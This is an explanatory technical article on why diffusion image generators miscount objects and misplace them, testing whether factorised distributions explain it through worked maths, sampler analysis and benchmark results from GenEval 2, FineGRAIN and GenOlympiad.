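# Why diffusion image generators fail at spatial composition and object counts, and whether factorised distributions explain it

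## How diffusion generators work and what a factorised distribution is

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise over many steps. The text-to-image systems Stable Diffusion and FLUX work this way. Such models draw single objects well, but they still put objects in the wrong place, draw the wrong number of them and lose detail in crowded scenes. One explanation is that the model learns a distribution over images that splits into independent parts, so it loses information about how one part of a picture should depend on another.

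### From noise to image

The method goes back to 2015, and Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, made it produce high-quality pictures at 256 by 256 pixels. It begins with a fixed recipe for spoiling images. Take a clean image x₀, which to a computer is a long list of pixel values, and add to each value its own random number from a bell curve (Gaussian noise), scaled by a noise level σ:

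x = x₀ + σε

At noise level σ = 0 the image is intact, and at a very high σ it is almost entirely hidden. Adding noise involves no learning, but the model must be trained to remove it.

The denoiser is a neural network that takes a noisy image and its noise level and predicts the clean image. Training adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between its prediction and the original. Some networks instead predict the noise, or the difference between noise and image (the "velocity"). *Guidance as Variance Matching* (2026) shows how simple arithmetic converts either into a prediction of the clean image.

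Many different clean images could have produced the same heavily noised image. The prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, weighted by how probable each one is. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025), a book-length introduction to the field, attributes the blurriness of predictions at high noise to this averaging. A single pass through the denoiser therefore gives a blurry image, so the generator has to remove the noise in steps.

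What guides the steps is the score, the gradient of the log probability of a noisy image. For every pixel, the score gives the direction and the rate at which a change in that pixel would make the whole image more probable. The denoiser supplies it almost for free. Writing D(x) for the denoiser's prediction, *In-situ Autoguidance* (2025) gives the standard conversion:

score ≈ (D(x) − x) / σ²

The score points from the noisy image towards the predicted clean one. Lai and colleagues stress that the score fully characterises its distribution, so anyone who knows the score everywhere can recover the probabilities. A denoiser with exact scores at every noise level would therefore capture every dependency between objects in a scene. The definition of a diffusion model doesn't require its distribution to factorise. If the distribution does factorise, the cause is some approximation.

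To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise. The denoiser predicts a clean image, the sampler moves the noisy image part of the way towards that prediction, and the cycle repeats at a slightly lower noise level. In Ho and colleagues' version, the sampler also adds a little fresh noise at each step. Maleki and Pourmoazemi (2025), in *Diffusion Models*, write such a step as a draw from a Gaussian whose centre depends on the whole current image and whose noise is independent from pixel to pixel. Because this noise is independent, agreement between distant pixels has to come from the centre, which the denoiser recomputes at each step from the result of all earlier draws.

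Lai and colleagues say the original method takes about 1,000 steps. Current text-to-image systems take 20 to 50, according to *LatentStore* (2026), a paper on storing generated images. The early steps set the global structure and the later ones add fine detail, so the number of objects and their rough positions presumably settle early, while the picture is still mostly noise.

### The prompt and the latent

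A condition specifies what the generator should draw. It is an extra input to the denoiser, such as a prompt, a count or an object's location. The model then works with the probability of an image given that condition. Diffusion models typically rely on a separate text encoder, such as CLIP, because they do not process text themselves (*Redirecting the Flow*, 2026). The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words that a network handles as single items) and turns them into lists of numbers, which the denoiser receives at every step.

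Most systems also exaggerate the effect of the prompt. The technique, classifier-free guidance, runs the denoiser with the condition and without it, and combines the two predictions. In the notation of Maleki and Pourmoazemi, λ sets the strength:

prediction = without + λ × (with − without)

At λ = 1 this is the ordinary prediction given the prompt. A larger λ pushes the image further in the direction the prompt already moved it. Guidance can only amplify differences in the denoiser's predictions, so if those predictions are the same for "left of" and "right of", raising λ will not separate them.

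Working directly on pixels is expensive, and *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) moved the denoising into a smaller space. An encoder network compresses each training image into a latent, a coarse grid with several numbers in every cell, and the diffusion model learns to generate latents. When the last denoising step is over, a decoder network expands the finished latent into pixels. (This encoder is separate from the text encoder.)

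Jiang, Du and colleagues (2026) report in *An Empirical Study of Training Pixel-Space Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that diffusion in a compressed latent space is now standard for large text-to-image systems. Their latent grid is eight times smaller than the image in each direction, so a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels becomes a grid of 128 by 128 cells. They trained the same architecture on the same data in both latent and pixel space. The latent version learned object structure and prompt agreement much sooner and stayed ahead with the same amount of computation. However, strong compression can discard fine detail, which limits how faithful the final image can be. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained in latent space first and converted the model to pixels afterwards, with about the same overall performance and faster generation.

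The question of splitting is much the same whether the units are pixels, cells of a latent or image tokens (discrete codes that some generators use instead of continuous values), because in each case the model has to produce many values that depend on one another.

### Joint, marginal and conditional probability

For two parts of a picture, A and B, the joint probability P(a, b) is the chance that A has the value a and B has the value b in the same picture. The marginal probability P(a) is the chance that A has the value a, whatever value B has. The conditional probability P(b | a) is the chance that B has the value b in pictures where A has the value a.

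The chain rule connects the three:

P(a, b) = P(a) × P(b | a)

The rule extends to any number of parts. For any ordering of the parts, the joint probability is the product of each part's probability conditional on all the parts before it. This is exact for every distribution, however strongly the parts depend on one another. Language models that generate one token at a time rely on this rule, and Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the joint distribution and the family of conditional distributions determine each other.

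A factorised distribution, in the sense at issue here, replaces the conditional terms with marginal ones:

Q(a, b) = P(a) × P(b)

This equals the true joint probability only if A and B are independent, meaning that knowing one doesn't change the probabilities of the other. *Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the two formulas for text generators that fill in several words at once. Such a model represents the joint distribution given by the chain rule but samples from the product of marginals. With a prompt, every term in both formulas becomes conditional on the prompt, and the difference between them remains.

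### Two cells and one object

Suppose a picture has two cells, left and right, and a prompt asks for exactly one object, with both positions equally likely. Each cell then holds the object in half of all correct pictures, so its marginal probability is 50%. Multiplying the marginals gives the last column below.

| Left cell | Right cell | Correct distribution | Product of marginals |
|---|---|---|---|
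| empty | empty | 0% | 25% |
| object | empty | 50% | 25% |
| empty | object | 50% | 25% |
| object | object | 0% | 25% |

A generator that samples each cell independently from its own marginal draws no object 25% of the time, one object 50% of the time and two objects 25% of the time. Half of its pictures are wrong, even though each cell holds an object as often as it should and the average number of objects is one. A generator that follows the chain rule draws an object in the left cell 50% of the time, then fills the right cell only if the left one is empty. The total correlation of the two cells is the information lost by using the product of the marginals, which here is one bit.

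Independent draws produce the right count less often as the number of cells grows. With ten cells, each with a 10% marginal probability of containing the object, they give exactly one object in about 39% of pictures, none in 35% and two or more in 26%.

Improving the marginals cannot fix this, since they are already perfect. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) makes the same point with words. In its example, a model has to complete a sentence with either "Harry Potter" or "Star Wars", and it chooses both words at the same time. Each word is plausible on its own, but the most likely result is "Harry Wars".

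The sampler of an image diffusion model does not toss one coin per cell, so it is worth seeing what the fault would look like inside a denoiser. Write 1 for a cell with an object and 0 for an empty one, and suppose that at noise level σ = 0.5 the noisy values are 0.7 on the left and 0.9 on the right. Both look rather like objects. Bayes' rule gives the correct probability that the object is on the left:

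P(left) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x_left − x_right) / σ²))

The formula depends on the difference between the two cells. It yields 31% for the left and therefore 69% for the right, so the next step pushes the left cell towards empty and the right one towards full. A denoiser that had learned only the marginals would put the fixed midpoint ½ in place of the other cell's value:

P(object in this cell) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x_cell − ½) / σ²))

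This gives 69% for the left and 83% for the right. Both cells move towards holding an object, so the picture most likely ends up with two. In any fully factorised distribution, the score at each part depends only on that part, because the logarithm of a product is a sum.

### The hypothesis

The factorisation hypothesis is the claim that composition fails because the model treats parts of an image as independent when the scene makes them dependent. The model would then miss conditional dependencies, which are what one part of an image implies about another, given the prompt and everything already fixed. If the prompt asks for three apples and three are already on the table, the rest of the table should hold none. If it asks for a cat to the left of a dog, the cat's position limits where the dog can be.

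The closest published statement concerns lettering. In *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied why generated signs so often show well-formed characters in a senseless order. They argue that the denoiser comes to predict each character mainly from that character's own region, so the characters are drawn separately. For their theoretical analysis, they use lists of entries, each +1 or −1, whose product must equal +1. The small network they analyse learns the marginal distribution of each entry separately. It then produces all possible lists equally often, and half of them break the rule. The two-cell picture is the smallest case of this problem, with +1 for an object, −1 for an empty cell and a required product of −1.

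A wrong count alone does not confirm that a factorised distribution is the cause. A generator may miscount because it was trained on too few pictures of seven apples, because the text encoder encoded the number imprecisely, or because the apples are too small to be represented separately in the latent. A factorised distribution would be suggested if each part were right on its own and the combinations were wrong about as often as they would be if the parts were drawn independently.

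Factorisation could enter a diffusion generator at several points. During sampling, the generator may draw many pixels or tokens at once, each from its own distribution, as masked diffusion does when it starts from hidden tokens and fills in several at a time. A method that combines concepts may compute a score for each concept separately and add the scores, which amounts to multiplying the distributions. The score at one pixel may depend only on a limited set of other pixels (a local score), so that a distant object has no influence on it. The training data may show too few combinations for the model to learn which features depend on each other. The text input may also reach the denoiser as a loose collection of words, which would undermine attribute binding, the matching of each property in the prompt to its object.

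### Splits that are true of the world

Treating features as independent is often correct. The colour of a car implies almost nothing about the shape of a cloud behind it, and a model that treats the two separately can draw a green car under a cloud shape that appeared in training only above red cars. This is an example of compositional generalisation, the ability to produce correct output for a combination of familiar concepts that was absent from training. Length generalisation is the related ability to draw more objects than any training image contained. Both seem to require treating some features separately, because a model that tied every feature to every other could only repeat the combinations in its training data.

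*Mechanisms of Projective Composition of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a case where the split is harmless. Suppose one model has learned empty backgrounds and several others have each learned a single object at a fixed place, with no overlap between the places. The sampler can then add up what each object model changes relative to the background to produce a picture with all the objects in the right places. This works because each object model alters only the pixels near its object.

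Whether such a split is exact depends on the condition, which here is the prompt. If the prompt for the two cells had been "an object on the left and nothing on the right", it would have fixed both cells, and the product of marginals would have been exact. "Exactly one object" leaves the position open, so the content of each cell depends on the other. No single rule about which cells are independent can therefore hold for all pictures.

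Models can also treat independent attributes as if they were linked. *Diffusion Models Do Not Implicitly Learn Conditional Independence* reports that standard conditional models do this even when the training data cover every combination of attributes, and that the error is much worse when some combinations are missing. It makes models worse at generating new combinations and needs the opposite remedy from treating dependent attributes as independent, which makes them worse at counts.

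## Which parts of a scene current generators get wrong

Current image generators nearly always draw the objects named in a prompt, and usually give them the right colour or material. Most of their mistakes are in the number of objects and the relations between them. The evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a method for scoring the resulting images.

### GenEval, a test that became too easy

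GenEval, published in 2023, was for years the usual benchmark for these skills. It has 553 short prompts in six categories: one object, two objects, counting, colours, positions, and two objects that each have their own colour. The counts range only from two to four. An object detector finds the objects in each image, and a program compares their number and position with the prompt. The best model at the time scored 61%, according to the survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026).

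*GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared these automatic marks with human judgements of images from eight models, the oldest from 2022. Three people judged each image. By their judgement, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana, got 93.1% of the prompts right, and 96.7% when the prompts were rewritten to be longer. The automatic marks were only 75.4% and 82.1%. The detector was trained on a standard set of photographs in which toothbrushes mostly appear in bathrooms or in people's hands, so when the model Bagel correctly drew a toothbrush above a bus, the detector labelled the toothbrush a bird.

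GenEval's automatic scoring therefore underrates recent models, which score close to the maximum when people grade their images. Developers still report GenEval scores. In July 2026, *Mage-Flow* (2026) listed automatic scores of 83% for Nano Banana Pro and 87% for FLUX.2 dev. Two months later, *LLaDA-Image* (2026) warned that GenEval rankings can differ substantially from human preferences.

### GenEval 2

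The replacement that Kamath and colleagues released in December 2025 has 800 prompts. Templates combine 40 objects, 18 attributes, six prepositions, three verbs and the numbers two to seven, mostly at random, so many scenes are unusual. Each object, attribute, relation or number counts as one "atom". "Two metal toys" has three atoms, and "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten. Each length from three to ten atoms has 100 prompts.

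For half of the prompts, human annotators marked every atom separately, with one annotator per image. In an earlier pilot, three people agreed unanimously on 91% of the cases. A prompt counted as correct only if all its atoms were. Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts did best, getting 85.3% of atoms right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. The table gives the percentages for five of the eight models with the original prompts.

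| Model | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions | Verbs | All atoms | Whole prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 55.1 | 30.4 | 22.3 | 11.7 | 17.8 | 33.7 | 2.5 |
| FLUX.1 dev | 88.4 | 68.3 | 55.6 | 37.0 | 44.4 | 67.0 | 15.3 |
| Bagel | 92.9 | 75.9 | 55.6 | 50.6 | 57.8 | 71.7 | 16.0 |
| Qwen-Image | 99.1 | 85.6 | 70.3 | 60.2 | 71.1 | 82.0 | 26.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 99.0 | 91.4 | 70.1 | 70.2 | 86.7 | 84.4 | 31.0 |

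This ordering is roughly what the factorisation hypothesis would predict. A generator can draw a cow, or make it plastic, by getting one region of the picture right, but "three cows" and "in front of" require several regions to be consistent with each other. However, too few training examples or a weak text encoder could produce the same ordering. The verb scores fit the hypothesis less well. "Chasing" involves two animals just as "behind" involves two objects, yet Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 86.7% of verbs right, close to its score for attributes. The attribute score also reflects more than single objects, because many of the errors were in attribute binding, where the generator gave a property to the wrong object.

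Rewriting the prompts helped some models much more than others. GPT-4o, a language model, expanded each prompt into a description of up to about 110 words, and annotators still marked the images against the original prompt. The share of prompts drawn entirely correctly rose from 15.3% to 29.5% for FLUX.1 dev and from 26.8% to 35.8% for Qwen-Image, but only from 31.0% to 32.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Since the generators were unchanged, about half of the prompts that FLUX.1 dev drew correctly after rewriting had failed before because of their wording, rather than because of limits in the image distribution it had learned.

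### Do failures on long prompts show missed dependencies?

Much of the gap between 85.3% of atoms and 35.8% of prompts comes from multiplying probabilities, rather than from a failure to combine things the model can do separately. If each atom independently has an 85.3% chance of being right, all ten atoms of a long prompt are right only 20% of the time.

The same reasoning gives a prediction for the whole benchmark. This is a rough calculation from the published scores, and Kamath and colleagues did not make it. The benchmark has equally many prompts of each length, so if p is a model's success rate on atoms, its predicted success rate on whole prompts is the average of p³, p⁴ and so on up to p¹⁰. For Qwen-Image with rewriting, the predicted rate is 38% and the observed rate is 35.8%. The next table compares predicted and observed rates for four models without rewriting, first for all prompts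 and then for shorter and longer ones.

| Model | All: predicted | All: observed | 3–6 atoms: predicted | 3–6 atoms: observed | 7–10 atoms: predicted | 7–10 atoms: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 dev | 11% | 15.3% | 18% | 29.5% | 4% | 1.0% |
| Bagel | 15% | 16.0% | 24% | 28.0% | 6% | 4.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 30% | 26.8% | 42% | 44.5% | 19% | 9.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 36% | 31.0% | 47% | 48.5% | 24% | 13.5% |

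Over all prompts, the predictions are close to what the annotators saw. With 400 images per model, chance can shift an observed score by four or five points, so the overall gaps for Qwen-Image and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image are barely larger than noise. On long prompts, the two best models got only about half as many right as the calculation predicts, a shortfall too large to be due to chance.

The calculation makes three assumptions, none of them quite true. One is that every kind of atom has the same success rate. Dropping it makes little difference: the flamingo prompt's predicted success rate is 18% if all ten atoms share one rate, and 22% with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's separate rates for objects, counts and so on. The observed rate for prompts of that length was 4%, or two images out of 50.

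Another assumption is that an atom is equally easy in a short prompt and a long one. This is more doubtful, since longer prompts usually put more objects in the same space. A fall in the success rate per atom from 84% to about 72% in ten-atom prompts would be enough to produce the observed 4%. All four models did better than predicted on short prompts and worse on long ones, as one would expect if atoms get harder when a prompt has more of them.

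The last assumption is that errors are independent. In practice they often occur together, because an image that leaves out the cow also gets the cow's material and position wrong. This concentrates the errors in fewer images and leaves more images entirely correct, which would raise the score for whole prompts.

Even perfectly independent errors would not show that the model has learned a factorised distribution over images. Imagine a generator that independently misreads each word of the prompt 15% of the time but then draws a fully consistent picture. It might read "five" instead of "seven" and draw exactly five flamingos. Its atoms fail independently, but its image distribution does not factorise. A generator can also be factorised without the atoms' success rates showing it. The prompt for the factorised two-cell generator described earlier, "exactly one object", contains only one count,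 so the missed dependency is inside a single atom and multiplying the success rates of different atoms can't reveal it.

*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey of these failures, argues that combining skills causes additional errors. It divides the rate at which a model satisfies a whole prompt by the product of the model's rates for counting, spatial relations and negation (leaving out what the prompt forbids). A ratio of 1 means that the skills succeed independently, and a lower ratio means that they interfere with each other. The survey states that the ratio is consistently below 1, citing a 2023 benchmark. Its worked example, in which three skills at 70% each give 20% joint success instead of the 34% expected under independence, is hypothetical.

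The GenEval 2 figures support this claim only for long prompts. For those prompts, the observed score divided by the predicted one is about 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and 0.47 for Qwen-Image, compared with almost 0.9 for both over the whole benchmark. The calculation may understate the interference because its success rates come from prompts that already combine several requirements. If adding a relation makes counting harder, the counting rate used in the multiplication already includes that drop.

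Interference between requirements does not clearly support the factorisation hypothesis. Vatsa and colleagues describe models that trade one requirement for another, for example by getting the layout right but the count wrong. If the layout affects the count, parts of the picture depend on one another, which a fully factorised distribution would not allow. This behaviour would better fit a model that represents some dependencies badly or lacks the capacity to track them all.

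### Denser prompts and narrower categories

Two benchmarks presented at ICLR 2026 use much fuller scenes than GenEval. *Everything in Its Place* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) introduces one of them, SpatialGenEval, which tests spatial skills with 1,230 long prompts from 25 kinds of real-world scene. Each prompt includes ten spatial requirements, ranging from position and layout to occlusion (one object partly hiding another) and cause and effect, with a multiple-choice question about each. The 23 models tested were weakest at the more complex spatial reasoning. The same team also trained three existing models further on 15,400 images with similarly dense descriptions, which raised their scores by 4.2%, 5.7% and 4.4%. So some of the difficulty comes from what the models saw in training, but more data of this kind brought only a modest gain.

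*Easier Painting than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 1,080 prompts with about 13,500 yes-or-no questions. The models had limited success with composition, meaning the objects, attributes and relations stated in the prompt, when scenes were dense. All of them did even worse when they had to infer something the prompt only implied. These inference errors provide little evidence about factorisation, because the model may never have inferred what to draw.

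*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed breakdown for older open models. It defines 27 ways in which an image can fail and uses 25 to 30 prompts to provoke each one. Human annotators judged the output of FLUX and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Four of the five models gave colours to the right objects in 93% to 97% of images, while Stable Diffusion XL did so in 40%. Success rates ranged from 23% to 63% for textures and from 10% to 50% for spatial relations. All five models scored 0% on prompts that required exact numbers of objects.

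That zero is much lower than the result in GenEval 2, where annotators marked 55.6% of the counts by FLUX.1 dev as correct. Part of the difference is that a typical prompt from Hayes and colleagues includes more than one count, such as exactly two red apples and precisely three yellow bananas on a plate. Two independent counts at 55.6% would both be correct 31% of the time, which is still far above zero. The remaining difference probably reflects the choice of prompts, which the researchers designed to make models fail. It may also reflect stricter marking, since FLUX scored only 66% on single-object prompts in a separate test, with 10% for two objects and 3% for three.

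Comparing colours with spatial relations is more informative, because the same people judged the same models on both. Most of these models could make the sheep red and the car white, which requires distinguishing the two objects. If the models were generally unable to connect the words of a prompt to separate parts of a picture, they would have had trouble with colours too.

### Products of late 2026

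Newer systems have improved on GenEval 2, though the evidence now comes from an automatic judge. A vision-language model (one that answers questions about images) estimates the probability that each atom is correct, and the image's score is the geometric mean of these probabilities. This method is more lenient than the human rule that every atom must be right. It gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6, while people gave it 31.0. *Look Back to Move Forward* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) reports an automatic score of 63.4 for Nano Banana 2, with 97.0% for objects, 95.1% for attributes, 83.7% for positions and 76.4% for counts. Its 56.1% for verbs is probably too low, because Kamath and colleagues found that the automatic judge is far stricter than people about verbs.

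The same paper describes a way to improve results without changing the generator. A planning model looks at each image, then either picks one of the attempts so far for an editing model to correct or starts again. With an updated version of Qwen-Image, this method scored 84.3. The planner was trained on GenEval 2-style prompts and submits the attempt that scores best on the benchmark's own measure, which inflates the score. Still, the result suggests that current models can produce many of these scenes when another system checks the whole picture and repairs it.

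Counting errors also stood out in a small August 2026 test using captions of real photographs. In *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026) gave four systems the 48 captions that a language model had rated hardest. With partial credit, Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100 and FLUX.2 scored 82.3. Among the caption requests that each of these two missed, counts were the most common, with nine cases for Nano Banana Pro and eight for FLUX.2. Nano Banana Pro also made seven errors in spatial relations. One caption described four swimmers on starting blocks numbered 5 to 8. FLUX.2 drew the sequence correctly, while Nano Banana Pro put four swimmers on the blocks but garbled the numbers and added more swimmers beside the pool. Small differences between the systems mean little, because AI models wrote and applied the criteria,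 no human checked the marks, and each system had only one attempt per caption.

*GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, October 2026) is the hardest test of current products. It has 801 prompts in nine areas, including a prompt for 23 dice that add up to 131. To check a count, a vision-language model draws a box around each object, and a program then counts the boxes. On questions that needed this kind of marking, the method raised agreement with human judges from 68.4% to 91.5%. The table shows the percentage of tasks in which an image met every requirement.

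| System | Quantity and precision | Spatial and 3D reasoning | Long-range consistency | All nine areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 17.1 | 11.2 | 24.4 | 23.9 |
| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 10.4 | 9.9 | 13.7 | 15.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 13.2 | 18.4 | 9.8 | 14.9 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 6.8 | 8.1 | 15.9 | 12.4 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 5.2 | 10.1 | 8.8 | 10.2 |
| FLUX.2 pro | 2.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 6.3 |

These percentages are scores on prompts chosen for their difficulty, not on ordinary use, which is why FLUX.2 can score 82.3 in one test and 6.3 in another. The areas are also broader than their names suggest. "Quantity and precision" includes exact angles and ruler readings, and "spatial and 3D reasoning" includes perspective drawing.

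Long-range consistency is the area most relevant to the factorisation hypothesis. Its tasks require distant parts of an image to agree, for instance by giving a character the same hat, clothes and rings in every panel of a comic. If lost connections between distant regions were the main weakness of these systems, this should be among their worst areas. Nano Banana Pro and Nano Banana 2 do slightly better here than their own averages, while the two GPT-Image models and FLUX.2 pro do worse than theirs. Nobody has matched the areas for difficulty, so these results are weak evidence for or against the hypothesis.

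Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, rewrite the prompts for GPT-Image-2.5. The overall score rose from 14.9% to 33.0%, and the score for quantity and precision rose from 13.2% to 24.3%. Prompts that need a calculation first, like the dice, improved by far the most, since the language model can choose the numbers in advance. But the score for spatial and 3D reasoning fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. Another language model, GPT-6 Astra, skipped the image generator and wrote a program that draws the picture. It scored 40.8% for quantity and precision and 26.7% for spatial and 3D reasoning, though its pictures looked less attractive. A program can store "35" as a number and repeat a drawing command 35 times, whereas an image generator has to produce the right count across the whole picture.

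Progress between versions has been uneven. OpenAI called ChatGPT Images 2.0 a "step change", particularly in placing and relating objects, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is better at rendering non-Latin text*. In the October test, the underlying model, GPT-Image-2, fully solved 10.1% of the spatial and 3D tasks, compared with 10.7% for its predecessor, although its score with partial credit was higher, at 24.9 compared with 19.3. The later GPT-Image-2.5 fully solved 18.4%. OpenAI has since released another version, announced on November 4 in *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), too late for any of these tests.

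General ratings are more favourable. For *Qwen-Image-Bench* (May 2026), professional annotators rated how well images matched their prompts on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT Image 2 received 8.96, Nano Banana 2 8.76, Qwen Image 2.0 Pro 7.21 and FLUX.2 Max 4.67. Such a rating can stay high when one of twelve objects is missing, so it cannot replace a test that checks each requirement.

Scores for commercial products are also harder to interpret as evidence about diffusion. According to Engadget, Images 2.0 can search the web and check its own output, so its scores reflect a larger system and not just the distribution an image model has learned. Open models such as FLUX.1 dev and Qwen-Image are more useful for finding the cause of errors, because researchers can change the sampler, the text input or the training data and measure the effect on the image.

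## Drawing many pixels or tokens in one step

The most literal version of the factorisation hypothesis is that image generators fail at spatial composition and counting because the sampler draws many pixels or tokens independently in the same step. In continuous diffusion, the kind described so far, this independence is an approximation that becomes more accurate as the steps get smaller. In masked diffusion, which fills in hidden tokens, it causes errors that better training cannot remove.

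### The reverse step in continuous diffusion

Suppose the sampler goes from noise level σ to a lower level s, and suppose for the moment that the clean image x₀ is available. Bayes' rule then gives the exact distribution of the less noisy image x′. It is a Gaussian with

centre = x₀ + (s²/σ²)(x − x₀)

variance of each pixel = s²(1 − s²/σ²)

The random parts of different pixels are independent, because the recipe for spoiling images gave every pixel its own noise. During generation there is no x₀, so the sampler uses the denoiser's prediction D(x) instead:

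x′ = D(x) + (s²/σ²)(x − D(x)) + independent noise in each pixel

This substitution is where the approximation enters. Many clean images could lie behind the noisy image x, and the exact distribution of x′ is a mixture with one Gaussian for each of them. Pixels are independent within each Gaussian but not across the mixture. In the two-cell picture from earlier, the candidates are "object on the left" and "object on the right", so a draw that makes the left cell fuller should usually make the right cell emptier. Replacing the candidates with their average removes that link. The covariance missing between pixels i and j is

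(1 − s²/σ²)² × Cov(x₀ᵢ, x₀ⱼ | x)

where the last factor is the covariance of the two clean values among all images that could have produced x.

A step removes a share h = 1 − s²/σ² of the noise variance. The missing covariance shrinks with h², but the variance of the fresh noise shrinks only with h, so the missing correlation is roughly proportional to h. In the earlier example, the noisy values are 0.7 on the left and 0.9 on the right, at σ = 0.5. If one step halves the noise variance, the two new values should have a correlation of −0.46, but the Gaussian step gives them a correlation of zero. If the step removes only 5% of the variance, it misses a correlation of −0.04. The information lost in a step grows with the square of the missing correlation. Steps a tenth of the size therefore lose about a hundredth as much each, and there are ten times as many of them, so the total loss falls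 to about a tenth.

The final pixels still depend on one another because the centre of each step depends on the whole noisy image. In the same example, the step that halves the noise variance has its centre at about 0.50 for the left cell and 0.80 for the right. If the draw lands there, the denoiser next predicts a 92% chance that the right cell holds the object. If the fresh noise instead pushes the left cell up to 0.75, that chance drops to 60%, even though the right cell's own value has not changed. Repeated corrections like this drive the two cells to opposite values.

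*When Diffusion Model Can Ignore Dimension* (2026) gives a theoretical bound on the error from using a finite number of steps. The bound falls in proportion to 1/K for K steps and depends on the entropy of the image's compressed code (the bits of uncertainty about which image will result) instead of the number of pixels. For the image compressor TiTok-L-32, the bound is at most proportional to 266/K, apart from a logarithmic factor. At 50 steps, 266/K is still above 5, so the result shows how the error shrinks but does not guarantee a correct count. It also suggests that crowded scenes need more steps, since a prompt for many objects usually allows many arrangements.

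Current systems take 20 to 50 steps, so some error of this kind must remain. A direct test would run the same model with far more steps than usual and count the objects in its images. If the model miscounts as often with 500 steps as with 50, the independent noise is not the reason.

### Samplers without fresh noise, and very few steps

Many samplers add no noise after the start. A deterministic step has the form

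x′ = D(x) + (s/σ)(x − D(x))

With a deterministic sampler, all the randomness is in the starting noise, which is independent from pixel to pixel. The finished pixels can still depend on one another, because each is a function of the entire starting noise. For the two cells, a perfect rule would compare the two starting values and put the object in the cell with the larger one, so every picture would have exactly one object even though the inputs are independent. With an exact score and small enough steps, the sampler follows this rule.

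Large deterministic steps blur the image instead of drawing its pixels independently. A single step from pure noise to a clean image gives D(x), which at that noise level is the average of all pictures that fit the prompt. In the two-cell example, this average has a half-strength object in each cell. The total is still one object, whereas independent draws from the marginals would produce two complete objects a quarter of the time. A sharp picture with six apples instead of five therefore looks more like the result of a factorised distribution than of a deterministic sampler with too few steps. The distinction is less clear in latent models, because the decoder may turn a blurred latent into a sharp image.

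Developers can also use distillation, which trains a second network to do the work of many steps in one or a few. *Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) distinguishes the older deterministic distillation from distribution matching. In deterministic distillation, the network learns to turn a given starting noise directly into the image the slow sampler would have produced from it. Distribution matching trains the network so that the distribution of its images is close to that of the original model's. When pixel values are continuous, neither method forces the pixels to be independent, because one network computes them all from the same noise.

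Discrete tokens are harder to produce in one step. The network outputs a separate probability distribution for each token, and the sampler draws from each one independently. If the input is just a grid of masked tokens, it contains no randomness that the draws could share.

### Masked diffusion and its loss

*MaskGIT* (2022) generates images by filling in many tokens in parallel. An encoder first turns each training image into a grid of discrete tokens. In *Fixed-Point Masked Generative Modeling* (2026), for instance, a 256 by 256 pixel image becomes a 16 by 16 grid of tokens. Training hides a random subset of the tokens, and the network learns to predict each hidden token from all the visible ones. To generate an image, the sampler starts with every token hidden. The network predicts them all, the sampler keeps some of the predictions and hides the rest again, and the cycle repeats until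 the grid is full.

The number of tokens revealed per step usually rises according to a cosine schedule. With 256 tokens and eight steps, the model would reveal about five tokens in the first step and 50 in the last.

Let V be the visible tokens and S the set that the sampler reveals next. A correct step would draw the whole set from the joint distribution

P(x_S | V)

but the sampler draws from the product

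∏ P(xᵢ | V), over every token i in S

Besnier, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Halton Scheduler for Masked Generative Image Transformer*, trace this to the training objective, which scores each token separately, so the network learns only the marginals. Their example is a flower with two petals whose shapes conflict. The reason is the same as for the Gaussian step. Hersche, Menet and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Coherent Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*, show for text that the reverse step factorises given the clean sequence, but that averaging over the possible clean sequences destroys the factorisation. Smaller steps help here too, but the smallest step is one token, so exact sampling of a 256-token grid takes 256 steps.

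The loss in one step is the conditional total correlation:

TC(S | V) = Σ H(xᵢ | V) − H(x_S | V)

H is the entropy, the average number of bits needed to specify a value. The first term is the total number of bits needed to specify the tokens in S separately, and the second is the number needed to specify them together. The difference is zero only if the tokens in S are independent given the visible ones. *Transformer-Based Masked Diffusion Models Provably Learn Distributions with Latent Structure* (2026) derives that, with perfect marginals, the loss over the whole generation is the sum of these differences over all steps.

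In *ParallelBench*, a study of text models, Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025) prove that this sum is also a lower limit. No network that draws tokens independently within a step can do better with the same grouping of tokens into steps. With the best possible grouping, the limit never rises as the sampler takes more steps, and it reaches zero when every step reveals one token.

### Five objects in ten cells

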